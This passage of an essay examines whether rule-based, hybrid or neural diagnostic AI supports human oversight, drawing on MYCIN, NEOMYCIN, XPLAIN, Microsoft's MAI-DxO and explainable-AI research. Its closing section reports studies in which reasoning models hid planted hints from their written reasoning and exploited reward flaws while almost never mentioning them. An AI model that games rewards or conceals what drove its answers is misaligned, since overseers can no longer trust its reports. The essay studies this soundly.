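
One answer is that societies often choose the safer option even when it works less well. If unstructured AI were dangerous enough, governments could require something slower. But every serious competitor would have to comply, and the more performance they had to give up, the more tempted they would be to cheat. The requirement might last if structure reduced a system's accuracy by 2%, but almost certainly not if it cut accuracy in half. A recent medical study provides one measurement of how much is lost in practice.

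### What Microsoft's diagnostic study measured

On 22 October 2026 Microsoft published results in *Science* for its Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). Yildirim reports in *Microsoft Says Its New AI Is More Than Twice as Good...* (2026) that the system correctly diagnosed 83.2% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. General physicians scored 36.1% with reference materials and about 22% without them. On more typical cases from emergency departments, the system scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%.

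MAI-DxO imposes an organised procedure on a language model. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier version of the study, explain how it works. A single model plays five doctors:

- Dr. Hypothesis lists the three most likely diseases with their probabilities and revises the list after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best separate the leading candidates.
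- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the favourite.
- Dr. Stewardship objects to expensive tests that would reveal little.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

After a debate, the panel asks a question, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

In the evaluation based on the journal's cases, the panel starts with two or three sentences about a patient. A second language model holds the full record and reveals a finding only when the panel specifically asks for it. If the panel orders a test that the real doctors never ran, the second model invents a result that fits the case. A third model grades the final diagnosis on a scale that physicians wrote.

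One patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model focused on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. With the panel, the same model considered poisons available in a hospital, asked the patient about hand sanitiser, and confirmed the correct diagnosis at a total cost of $795.

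To see what the procedure adds, we need the score of the same model without it. The Chinese technology site DoNews gives that comparison for GPT-5 on the hard cases, in *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026):

| Who made the diagnosis | Accuracy | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| General physicians with reference materials | 36% | $4,725 |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| GPT-5 with the panel | 83.2% | $5,430 |
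| The panel with a spending limit | 80.9% | $2,241 |

The panel made GPT-5 more accurate and cut the estimated cost by about a third, which is a counterexample to the claim that structure always reduces capability. With a spending limit, the panel was also much cheaper than the physicians, although the most accurate version cost more than they did.

Still, most of the lead over the physicians came from the model. GPT-5 alone was about 43 points ahead of them, and the panel added 4.3. Yesil (2026) draws the same conclusion in *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases*.

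The panel also tends to improve accuracy less for stronger models, as the bitter lesson would predict. In the 2025 version, it raised accuracy by an average of 11 points across models from several companies. For o3, the best of them, it added only 3.3 points, from 78.6% to 81.9%, and Nori and colleagues could not rule out chance. However, GPT-5 is stronger than o3 and gained slightly more, and the panel saved a good deal of money with both models.

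The study provides much less evidence about explicit knowledge. MAI-DxO organises a discussion and has no store of medical rules like RULE036 that a specialist could read and correct. Nori and colleagues say that Dr. Hypothesis updates its probabilities "in a Bayesian manner", but Dr. Hypothesis is a role that the language model plays, and they describe no separate program that does the arithmetic. We therefore can't tell from the results whether adding a knowledge base like MYCIN's, or a Bayesian network, would make a model better or worse at diagnosis.

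Microsoft's study did not measure oversight either. It scored diagnoses and costs, but did not test whether doctors who saw the panel's debate caught more of its mistakes. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, say that the approach promotes auditability, and a list of candidate diseases does give a doctor something to question.

The comparison with physicians also has limits. The researchers expect a smaller gap between the system and specialists, who would normally handle such cases. All the patients in the journal's cases were ill, so that part of the study could not measure how often the system diagnoses disease in healthy people. Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO at a hospital in Boston.

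### Which old failures would return

Language models have largely removed the obstacle that held back early diagnostic programs. Nori and colleagues point out that Bayesian systems reached expert level decades ago in kidney disease, pathology and trauma care. Few hospitals adopted them, partly because specialists had to supply detailed figures for how each finding relates to each disease. A language model can immediately estimate almost any of these figures, but someone still has to check whether the estimates are accurate.

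Language models have also made systems less rigid. MYCIN could ask only about facts that its rules mentioned, whereas MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitiser without anyone having to write a rule for it.

Sceptics expect the other failures to return, because they arise in the explicit part of a hybrid. A knowledge base drafted by a language model in a week must still be kept correct for years, and it will probably be larger than one written by hand. A formal checker will miss any danger that nobody specified, just as expert systems gave poor advice at the edge of what their rules covered. Labels may mislead, since a network can attach the word "contaminant" to something other than contamination.

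I find these three predictions more convincing than the forecast that developers will abandon structure altogether. Whether they do will depend on the kind of structure. Developers will keep a panel that saves $3,000 a case until a stronger model does as well without it, but they will need another reason to pay for a knowledge base that only helps the overseer.

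## The case that oversight depends on recorded reasons and tasks, whatever the architecture

Some researchers who built explanation systems came to think that the format of a system's knowledge matters less than they had assumed, although both sides of the argument about hybrids treat it as the main issue. These researchers held that people can oversee a system if its builders recorded why they designed it as they did, and if its explanations help with the work people are doing. A program written entirely in readable rules can lack both recorded reasons and useful explanations.

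### What a list of rules records

William Clancey joined the MYCIN project in January 1975 and soon came across a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under seven. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that he understood every word but could not see why the rule was correct. The reason is that the drug can discolour growing teeth. He had labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but by 1993 he thought a more accurate label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know".

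A reviewer who treats the printout as a model that particular people built for a purpose, rather than as a store of medical knowledge, has to check more than whether each rule is true. The reviewer also needs to know what those people were trying to achieve and what they chose to simplify.

In 1983 Clancey analysed MYCIN's rules and wanted builders to store a justification with each one. He thought of a justification as objective proof that the rule was correct. Ten years later he called it a design rationale, a record of why someone built the rule that way. People can always find further arguments for or against a rule, and which ones matter depends on the circumstances, so a rationale cannot prove a rule correct. But it can help people interpret and improve the rule, especially if it records what went wrong with the previous version.

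The rationale for the tetracycline rule might record that an earlier version ignored age, and that a physician objected when the program recommended the drug for a four-year-old because it could stain the child's teeth. Years later, a doctor might have a young patient with a deadly infection that only tetracycline could cure. The doctor would know from the rationale why the rule existed, and could decide that stained teeth were the lesser harm.

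Clancey found that turning every such reason into another rule has drawbacks. NEOMYCIN, his successor to MYCIN, followed the general advice to "generalize questions". Builders could replace this advice with the conditions that justify it, for example that the doctor is in a hurry and the finding is rare. The program would then need information on how rare each finding is and whether the doctor is in a hurry. It would also stop following the advice in situations that nobody had listed, even where the advice would have helped.

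Clancey also came to reject the idea that a design can be a "glass box" whose workings anyone can see. Whether people can see how a program works depends partly on what they already know and do. Looking back, he would have given MYCIN to medical students, shown them cases it handled well, and challenged them to defeat it with new cases from the clinic and explain why it failed. Students could do the first part of this exercise with a neural network too.

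### What specialists leave unsaid

Builders can record only the reasons and rules they obtain. Clancey writes that his colleagues saw knowledge engineers as something like priests, who passed on the experts' word and added nothing to it. The MYCIN group realised that physicians knew more than the program, but assumed that the rest was just more rules.

The sociologist Harry Collins had already found evidence against this assumption. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he studied laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser. None succeeded from published descriptions alone, and those that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. Collins attributed this to tacit knowledge, which people use without putting it into words. He later argued that an expert system can appear to contain an expert's skill because its users supply what is missing. To answer MYCIN's question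 about whether penicillinase had been added to a culture, for instance, a doctor had to know where to look and whether to believe the record.

The anthropologist Diana Forsythe's *Studying Those Who Study Us*, a collection of essays published after her death in 1997, draws on years of fieldwork among AI researchers who built expert systems. She noticed that they left out a great deal when they described their jobs. For example, they mentioned writing code but not the meetings and messages that took up much of the day. They collected knowledge from specialists in much the same way, often interviewing a single expert and seldom watching that person work.

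Forsythe thought these omissions helped explain why expert systems failed at the limits of what their rules covered. The builders considered such failures a purely technical problem. Fieldwork can show that interviews missed things, but not how many of the failures resulted from those omissions.

In *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, an essay for a course at MIT, Roy objects that Forsythe focused too narrowly on the engineers. Roy argues that any notation commits its users to assumptions about what exists and how to reason about it, and so distorts the knowledge they put into it. If so, better interviews would not recover everything, and the format does affect what is lost.

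Forsythe herself later helped design a program to answer questions from people with migraine, described in *An intelligent interactive system for delivering individualized information to patients* (Buchanan, Moore and colleagues, 1995). Bruce Buchanan had helped lead the MYCIN project. His new team expected patients to want textbook information about the physiology of migraine and the side effects of drugs, and neurologists told them to expect the same.

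The team then spent 70 hours watching consultations at seven sites around Pittsburgh and interviewed 12 migraine sufferers elsewhere. Patients had other concerns, including the fear that their headaches were a sign of something life-threatening. The team had the program address this fear before it explained how to take the medicine. Interviewing more specialists would not have helped, because they did not know what the users needed. Forsythe was still dissatisfied and wrote an essay about the hidden cultural assumptions in the finished system.

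A hybrid in which a language model drafts the rules would still have this problem. The model may learn some habits that no textbook states, but it can learn little about habits that nobody has written about.

### Explanation as an exchange

Interest in explanation revived with the rise of neural networks in the 2010s. From 2017 to 2021, the US defence research agency DARPA funded a programme on explainable AI. Clancey says in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research* that his job, with Robert Hoffman, Gary Klein and Shane Mueller, was to present psychological models of explanation to the programme's AI researchers.

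*Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) argues that the field of explainable AI was repeating old mistakes. According to the paper, developers typically started with an untested belief, such as that explanations should be simple, and built a program based on it, often without checking whether the program helped anyone. They also ignored more than 40 years of research on expert systems and on intelligent tutoring systems, which are programs that adapt their teaching to each student. Tutoring researchers had found that a good tutor needs a model of what the student believes and must help the student compare cases and connect scattered pieces of knowledge.

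Mueller and his co-authors regard explanation as a process in which two parties reach a common understanding. A statement explains something only if it answers a question that a particular person has. Many systems explain an image classifier's decision with a heat map, which highlights the parts of the image that most influenced the decision. The heat map may help a developer find a bug, but a radiologist who wants to know when to distrust the classifier may learn little from it.

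The right explanation also depends on the user's task. In a talk to a panel of the US National Academies, Clancey (2019) complained that the map program on his phone would recommend a new route but could not show afterwards how much time the change had saved. A driver needs this information to decide whether to follow the next recommendation, and can use it without knowing how the program chooses routes.

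Clancey's other example was the Boeing 737 Max. Two of these planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, after automatic software repeatedly pushed the nose down. He said an explanation module would not have prevented the crashes, because the failures lay in how Boeing and the regulator designed and certified the system and trained people to use it. The software was conventional code that engineers could read, so the example also suggests that a readable format is not enough.

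### Measures of whether an explanation works

If explanations are supposed to help people do something, researchers can test whether they do. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Measures for explainable AI*, propose six measures:

| Measure | How researchers obtain it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Goodness | Independent researchers go through a checklist, such as whether the explanation shows how reliable the system is | Users may still find the explanation inadequate |
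| Satisfaction | Users rate seven statements after working with the system | People can be satisfied with a flawed understanding |
| Mental model | Users predict the system's output, find errors planted in an explanation, or draw how the system works | Different tasks can give different results |
| Curiosity | Users tick their reasons for requesting an explanation, such as surprise | The answers do not show whether the explanation helped |
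| Trust | Users rate eight statements, such as whether they are wary of the system | A single rating misses changes over time |
| Performance | Researchers record how well people and system do the task together, and how easily users can correct the system | People can perform well with a wrong understanding |

The group recommends using several measures because they can give conflicting results. In one earlier study, people who drew better diagrams of a system were no better at predicting its behavior. In another, people ran a simulated industrial process well despite a limited or even incorrect understanding of it.

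Trust needs particular care, since a good explanation should lower it when the system is unreliable. The group also leaves it to policy to decide what success rate is acceptable. A spinal surgeon with a 90% success rate would seem like a miracle worker, while a carpal tunnel surgeon with a lower rate might be in trouble.

The group tested its measures only in small studies, but others have begun to use similar ones. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), for example, participants rated explanations on a satisfaction scale worded almost the same as the group's. Satisfaction is easy to measure, but it is a weaker indicator of oversight than people's ability to predict or correct a system.

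Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating machine-generated explanations*, add a scale for how much an explanation helps users work things out for themselves:

1. It shows which features the system looked at.
2. It gives examples the system got right.
3. It gives examples the system got wrong.
4. It shows the system's rules or reasoning.
5. It explains why the system failed.
6. It lets users change a case and see how the output changes.
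7. It lets users give feedback that improves the system and its explanations.

One study rated 34 explainable AI systems and found that many offered only low-level explanations. The ratings required a lot of judgement, since two raters agreed on only about half of them at first.

MYCIN could print the rules behind a conclusion, which would reach level 4. A neural network could reach level 6 without anyone understanding its weights, because users only need to change the input and run it again. The scale therefore gives some support to the view that people can get useful explanations from either kind of system, though level 5 is harder to reach without knowing how the system works.

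### What an explanation is worth for a decision

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) uses decision theory to calculate how much an explanation could improve performance. In its main example, a doctor decides whether to perform a biopsy. The doctor scores 1 for a biopsy if the patient has the disease, 0 if the patient does not, and a fixed amount in between, say 0.5, for not performing the biopsy.

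Suppose that 40% of patients have the disease. A doctor who knows nothing else should never do a biopsy, and will score 0.5. Now suppose that a scan divides the patients into two equal groups, in which 70% and 10% have the disease. The best policy is to do a biopsy only in the high-risk group, which raises the average score to (0.7 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.6, so the scan is worth at most 0.1.

Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed only from the patient's data and the model's prediction adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both. It can still help real doctors, who may not use the data fully. Suppose doctors already gain 0.08 from the scan on their own, and an explanation can add at most 0.02. An improvement of 0.01 is then half of what was possible, but without knowing that limit, a reader might think the explanation almost useless.

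Using real hospital records, Guo and colleagues estimated the maximum gain at 0.12, about a quarter of the score available without looking at individual patients. They also applied the method to research on how neural networks work internally, so it does not require a particular architecture.

It does require a right answer and an agreed way to score decisions. A reader of Hullman's post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* pointed out a difficulty with this requirement. Suppose an AI counsellor advises a student against studying physics because she would probably regret it, and explains that the physics department mistreats women. She might enrol out of indignation. If the score counts only regret, the explanation has made her decision worse, even though it gave her information she cared about. Hullman agreed that a fuller theory should cover cases where the task is wrongly specified.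 Such cases matter for oversight because people may want an explanation to find out whether a system is pursuing the wrong goal.

### When nobody can tell what the system computes

Good documentation cannot make up for not knowing what a system does. Clancey could ask a physician about the tetracycline rule because a person had written it for a reason. Nobody chose the individual weights of a neural network, so nobody can record reasons for them. Developers can document why they selected certain data and what they rewarded during training, but the network may have learned something other than what they intended.

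Developers might include many young patients in the training data so that a network learns not to recommend tetracycline for them. The network might instead learn to avoid the drug whenever a record comes from a children's hospital. It would then still recommend tetracycline for a four-year-old in a general hospital, even though the developers' rationale was clear and accurate. Tests would reveal the error only if they included such a patient. If the behaviour came from a readable rule, a reviewer could see that the rule referred to the hospital instead of the child's age, and correct it before anyone was harmed.

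Clancey's experience supports this reply. He said in 2019 that the MYCIN team used its explanation system every day to refine the program, and that a lack of explanations is a real problem for programmers. Recorded reasons would not have been enough, because the team had to find out which rules had produced a particular mistake. Architecture therefore makes some difference, although the tetracycline rule and the 737 Max show that readable code can still leave people without the information they need.

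Users could look for the hospital error by changing one fact at a time to see whether the advice changed. But someone would have to suspect that the hospital mattered, and some errors appear only when several facts occur together. Even 20 yes-or-no facts about a patient allow more than a million combinations. A readable rule would make the search much shorter, if the system actually used that rule.

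## Does a readable rule trace explain why the system decided as it did?

When a doctor asked MYCIN for an explanation, the program printed the rules it was using. Its explanations were therefore faithful, meaning that they reported what had produced the output. But its builders found that a faithful explanation can still leave a doctor or student without the reason for a decision. Later researchers tried to supply that reason, and some accepted less faithful explanations to do so.

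### WHY and HOW

MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe added a command, RULE, that displayed the LISP code of the rule behind the program's current question. The group realised that doctors could use the command too if the program printed the rule in English. As *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* recounts, Randall Davis later replaced RULE with WHY and added another command, HOW. This was the start of his thesis program, TEIRESIAS, which helped experts find and repair faulty rules.

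The WHY and HOW commands both rely on a record of the consultation called the history tree. Each node represents a goal and lists the rules MYCIN tried for it. If a rule failed, the node also records the condition that stopped it. MYCIN answers WHY by moving up the tree and HOW by moving down it.

Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his 1983 paper, prints a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether a patient is a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences against infection. The doctor types WHY three times:

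1. The first WHY brings up Rule 343. If the patient is not a compromised host, then the patient is definitely not immunosuppressed.
2. The second brings up Rule 395. If the patient is not immunosuppressed, then the patient has definitely not received corticosteroids, a type of steroid drug.
3. The third brings up Rule 543. MYCIN has already established that the patient has bacterial meningitis and that only circumstantial evidence is available. If the patient is receiving corticosteroids, there is evidence for *E. coli* (0.4) and two other bacteria.

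The doctor then answers no. Rules 343 and 395 apply, so MYCIN concludes that the patient has not received steroids, and Rule 543 fails. After the consultation, the doctor can trace back through the same chain of rules. If the doctor asks how MYCIN reached its conclusion about the steroids, it cites Rule 395 and the question the doctor answered.

HOW can also show how a certainty factor built up. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives an example in which the doctor had suggested *E. coli* with a certainty factor of 0.3, and three rules raised it to 0.47, 0.55 and then 0.74. When the doctor asked how MYCIN had established the result of a laboratory stain, MYCIN replied "You said so" and gave the number of the question the doctor had answered. The trace ended there because MYCIN had no information about how the doctor knew.

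### Explaining what did not happen

A doctor may also want to know why MYCIN did not reach some conclusion. The history tree is little help, because a rule the program never tried leaves no record. The builders had to write extra routines, called specialists, to answer such questions.

A specialist first finds every rule that could have led to the missing conclusion. The rules use only about 60 standard components, so a program can read what each rule concludes. The specialist then works out what stopped each rule. This step depends on how the inference engine operates, which the programmers wrote into each specialist by hand. If someone changed the engine and forgot to update a specialist, its answers could become false while still sounding right.

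Scott and colleagues give an example in which a user asks whether MYCIN checked a patient's blood count. It had not, because it would have needed the count only to decide whether an organism was a contaminant. The user asks why MYCIN did not need to determine that, and it lists six rules that would have used the answer. The user picks Rule 159 and learns that it failed at its first condition, which required some suspicion of a particular bacterium. Each answer is correct, but the user has to choose the next question well to find the full reason.

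### The missing reasons behind the tetracycline rule

Clancey's 1983 analysis gives the tetracycline rule an age limit of eight and explains the concern about stained teeth in steps: the drug binds to minerals in growing bones and teeth, the teeth discolour permanently, and people consider this a harm worth avoiding. MYCIN's rule contains none of these steps, but its advice is just as good without them because they are the same for every child.

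When Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules they followed, the physicians often could not, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not recalling steps they had used but left out of the rules. So a builder who wants to store reasons may have to look for them outside the expert's own account.

The builder must also decide how much of the explanation to store, since each step can be explained by further steps, down to the chemistry of the drug. Clancey suggests that people are satisfied once an explanation reaches a pattern they already know. For example, most rules against giving an antibiotic exist to prevent an undesirable change in the body, and few readers need an explanation of why black teeth are undesirable.

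However, an explanation that satisfies people may still be false. Medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis by imagining that the bacteria eat the glucose. Biologists have since discredited this explanation, but students can still use it to remember the rule.

The true reason behind a rule matters for oversight because it shows when the rule no longer applies. *Coccidioides*, a fungus that can cause meningitis, normally infected people who had been to California's San Joaquin Valley. One year, unusual winds carried it to the San Francisco Bay Area, and people who had not travelled fell ill. If a rule required a visit to the valley, its trace would correctly show that the patient had not been there, but the diagnosis would still be wrong. A doctor who knew how the fungus reached people could see that the rule had stopped working.

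### Strategy in the order of the conditions

Rule 535 links alcoholism to two of the bacteria that cause meningitis. Its conditions are that the infection is meningitis, that only circumstantial evidence is available, that the meningitis is bacterial, that the patient is older than 17, and that the patient is an alcoholic. Their order makes no logical difference, but it affects what MYCIN does, because MYCIN checks conditions in order and stops at the first failure. Since the age condition comes before the alcoholism condition, MYCIN never asks whether a small child is an alcoholic. Putting the first three conditions at the start makes MYCIN establish the general type of disease before it considers particular bacteria.

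The person who wrote the rule thus used the order of its conditions to specify how to conduct a diagnosis. MYCIN's trace prints all five conditions as if they had the same purpose. A specialist who later reordered the conditions to tidy the list could change the program's behaviour without changing any medical statement in the rule.

The order of the rules is more misleading. MYCIN tries the rules for a goal in numerical order, and the numbers reflect when someone entered them. Rule 535 comes before Rule 543, so the program asks about alcohol before steroids. A faithful answer to "Why this question first?" would be that someone typed in the alcohol rule earlier. A student who assumed the order was good medical practice would learn a habit nobody intended to teach.

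Builders can turn some of this hidden knowledge into rules, such as one stating that children are probably not alcoholics. Looking back in 1993, Clancey asked in what sense such a rule would make the meaning more explicit, since MYCIN had no understanding of alcoholism with or without it. A human reviewer could at least check the new rule.

### One format for different kinds of link

MYCIN's rules also fail to show what kind of connection they describe. *Major Lessons from This Work* lists seven kinds that the program generally did not distinguish. Five of them show why the difference matters to someone deciding whether to trust a rule in a new setting:

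| Kind of link | Example | What could make the rule fail |
|---|---|---|
| Chance association | At one hospital, proportionally more left-handed people have had *E. coli* infections | Using it anywhere else |
| Statistical correlation | Outbreaks of one type of meningitis go with crowded housing | A change in who lives in such housing, or in how many are vaccinated |
| Rule of thumb from experience | Drugs by mouth are less reliable in children than injections | A new form of the drug |
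| Cause | Streptomycin can cause deafness | A dose or treatment that prevents the damage |
| Definition | All *E. coli* are gram-negative rods | Only a mistake in the definition or in how someone applies it |

The certainty factor does not supply the missing explanation. Clancey found that in causal rules the factor usually combined how likely a diagnosis was with how important it was to consider that diagnosis when choosing treatment. A reader who saw a factor of 0.4 could not tell whether the disease was fairly likely or merely too dangerous to overlook.

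### GUIDON's failure and the design of NEOMYCIN

These omissions became obvious when Clancey built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. The MYCIN group concluded that, contrary to their earlier assumption, a knowledge base good enough to solve problems was not necessarily good enough for teaching.

A MYCIN rule about protein in the spinal fluid shows the difficulty. It divides the protein level into five ranges and gives each range certainty factors for and against bacterial, viral, fungal and tubercular infection. A student could memorise this table but would have trouble understanding it. An expert said more simply that a level below 40 suggests a virus and a level above 100 suggests one of the others. When pressed, the expert added that low protein points to a short-term illness and high protein to a severe or long one, because infection of the membranes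 around the brain stimulates protein production. MYCIN did not contain this last fact, which makes most of the table easy to remember.

GUIDON could not explain MYCIN's approach to a case either, because much of the order in which MYCIN asked its questions was arbitrary. For the same reason, GUIDON could not use that order to judge whether a student was approaching a diagnosis sensibly. Clancey studied the rules closely but did not compare how much students learned, so his evidence is stronger on what was missing than on how much the gaps harmed teaching.

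In NEOMYCIN, Clancey separated the medical facts from the strategy for using them. He organized diseases and findings into explicit hierarchies, with labels such as "cause", "subtype" and "unusual cause". He wrote the strategy as metarules, which are rules about how to use other rules. The metarules mentioned no particular disease.

One of NEOMYCIN's metarules is to pursue unusual causes if there are any. When the current hypothesis is bacterial meningitis, the program looks up its unusual causes, which include a group of gram-negative rods. A low white blood cell count would be evidence for these, but the program first asks the broader question of whether the patient is a compromised host. A doctor who wonders why can learn that the program is checking whether it needs to consider unusual causes. MYCIN asked the same question in the earlier consultation but could offer only Rule 343 as its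 reason.

Clancey also wrote a program that explained MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis by fitting them to the usual course of an infection, from the organism's entry into the body to the symptoms. Its explanation of the alcoholism rule was that alcoholics have weaker defences and may inhale secretions, which lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs.

Reorganising the rules for NEOMYCIN took many hours of consultation with the people who had written them. Some of the metarules still ran in an order that the program could not justify, so part of the strategy remained implicit. Literal English translations of the metarules were also often too abstract to be useful, and the builders had to work out how to relate them to the patient at hand.

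### XPLAIN and the record of how a program was built

Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, compares an expert system to a cook who follows a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. The programmer had reasons for the program's steps but didn't store them, because the program could run without them. Swartout solved this by having another program write the expert system and record the decisions it made along the way.

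He tested the idea on a program that gave advice on digitalis, a heart drug with a small margin between a helpful dose and a poisonous one. Too much calcium in the blood (hypercalcemia) makes the drug more dangerous. The original program explained its response to high calcium by translating its code into English: "I set the factor of reduction due to hypercalcemia to 0.75." It also reported non-medical bookkeeping steps, such as adding a condition to a list, but could not explain why calcium mattered.

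XPLAIN starts from two separate stores of knowledge. The domain model contains facts, such as that high calcium and digitalis both make parts of the heart more likely to set their own rhythm, which can lead to a fatal disturbance. The domain principles contain general methods. One method, which applies to any drug, is to check for findings that add to a danger the drug also causes and to reduce the dose if any are present.

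The program writer then works from the top down:

1. It begins with the goal "administer digitalis" and breaks it into smaller goals, including "anticipate toxicity".
2. It finds the principle for anticipating the toxicity of a drug and searches the domain model for findings that fit.
3. It finds two, high calcium and low potassium.
4. It writes a check for each, and continues until every goal consists of basic operations the computer can carry out.

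The record of these steps is a tree, which Swartout calls the refinement structure. If a doctor asks why the adviser needs the calcium level, XPLAIN finds the current step in the tree and retrieves the facts and the principle that led to it. It then generates the explanation that high calcium and digitalis have the same effect on the heart, so the adviser lowers the dose if calcium is high. If it has already explained the potassium check, it shortens the explanation and points out the similarity.

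This explanation goes beyond a trace of the rules and is still faithful, because the facts it cites shaped the program. A reviewer who found a false statement in the domain model could also see which parts of the adviser depended on it. However, XPLAIN got any numerical weights it needed from the developer, so it could justify lowering the dose better than it could justify the size of the reduction.

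Swartout listened to medical students and fellows as they used an advisory program. They mainly asked how the program did something, why that was reasonable, and what its questions to them meant. He later rebuilt major portions of the program with a system called XPLAIN, which addressed the first two types of question, and argued from examples that the new explanations were better. One user of the original program had been unsure whether "stable" kidney function could include function that was steadily poor, and XPLAIN had no way to detect such a misunderstanding.

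### Giving up fidelity for clarity

In *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, Wick and Thompson (1992) argued that traces suited the engineers who maintained a system far better than the people who used it, because a trace lists detailed steps in the order the program took them. People explaining a solution usually leave out dead ends and rearrange the remaining steps, and they may add an argument they thought of only afterwards.

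*A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems* (Lacave and Díez, 2004) describes how Wick and Thompson's program, REX, imitated this. The expert system solves the problem and passes on a set of cues about its reasoning. A filter keeps some of these cues. A second program, with its own knowledge of how to explain things in that field, then builds an argument that leads to the same conclusion and accounts for the cues that were kept. Kühn and Birk (1993) applied reconstruction to plans for machining metal parts in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*.

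The filter determines how faithful the explanation is. If it lets nearly everything through, the explanation has to follow the original reasoning closely, but when only the conclusion gets through, the second program can produce whatever argument is most convincing.

An explainer that is free to give reasons the system didn't use can hide errors. Suppose a typo in a rule makes a system diagnose *E. coli* whenever a patient is over 60, and a 70-year-old patient takes steroids. The explainer could correctly state that steroids weaken the body's defences and that *E. coli* is then a common cause of infection. The doctor would find this persuasive and the faulty rule would go uncorrected, whereas MYCIN's clumsy trace would have printed the rule about age.

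A reconstructed explanation can therefore help someone judge whether a conclusion is reasonable, but it is weak evidence of how the system will behave on the next patient. Few developers adopted either XPLAIN's approach or Wick and Thompson's. Lacave and Díez found in 2004 that most expert systems and software packages of the time gave even poorer explanations than MYCIN.

### Explaining a conclusion that has no chain of rules

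A Bayesian network computes a posterior probability from all the evidence together, so it has no sequence of rules to print. An explanation can instead contain the reasons that a rule leaves out. For example, one of MYCIN's rules treats a rash of tiny red spots as evidence for *Neisseria*, a cause of meningitis, unless the patient has leukaemia, but it does not include the reason for this exception.

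In a network, an arrow would run from *Neisseria* to the rash and another from leukaemia to the rash, because either disease can cause it. Suppose that 10% of the patients under consideration have *Neisseria* and 1% have leukaemia, independently of each other. The chance of a rash is 80% with *Neisseria* alone, 50% with leukaemia alone, 90% with both and 2% with neither. For a patient with a rash and leukaemia, the probability of *Neisseria* is:

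> (0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.50) = 0.17

For a patient with a rash and no leukaemia, the same calculation gives 0.82. The model now shows the reason for MYCIN's exception. Leukaemia already accounts for the rash, so the rash is much weaker evidence of infection.

Lacave and Díez distinguish several ways to explain such a result. A program can report the most probable combination of causes, which for the patient with leukaemia is leukaemia without *Neisseria*. It can show how one variable responds to its neighbours, or trace the main paths through the graph from the evidence to the conclusion. It can also change or remove a finding and recompute the answer, which is called sensitivity analysis. Here, removing the leukaemia finding raises the probability of *Neisseria* from 17% to 78%.

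These methods are accurate about the model, but a story that presents the evidence step by step depends on the order someone chooses:

| Order in which the explanation presents the findings | At the start | After the first finding | After the second finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rash, then leukaemia | 10% | 78% | 17% |
| Leukaemia, then rash | 10% | 10% | 17% |

Leukaemia is strong evidence against *Neisseria* in the first version, but it changes nothing when it appears in the second. Both versions are correct, and nothing in the network makes one preferable to the other. An explanation of a Bayesian network is therefore partly a reconstruction, but anybody can check it against the graph and the numbers.

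The arrows also don't show whether the builder meant a cause or only a useful correlation, and the arithmetic is the same for both. A network shows why leukaemia weakens the evidence from a rash, but not why leukaemia causes rashes. To explain that, the builder would need to add more variables or attach a written reason, as with a rule.

Lacave and Díez, who were developing a network for diagnosing prostate cancer, found that such networks were good at displaying lines of reasoning graphically but worse than the best rule-based systems at holding a dialogue and at adapting an explanation to what the user already knew.

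### The written reasoning of language models

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but nothing in their design guarantees that this text mentions what determined the answer. The text reads like the explanation Clancey wanted, with medical mechanisms, general principles and a sensible order. The models can also answer follow-up questions far more flexibly than MYCIN could.

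Researchers can test this by planting a cause and checking whether the model mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer to the suggested one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Explanations that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity did not cause the omissions.

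The same study trained models on tasks with a planted flaw that let them earn a reward for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases. In five of the six tasks, they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested models without planted hints in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked models pairs of questions such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Some models systematically answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. The same Claude model looks nearly perfect on this test but poor on the test with hints, so no single percentage can describe how faithful a model is.

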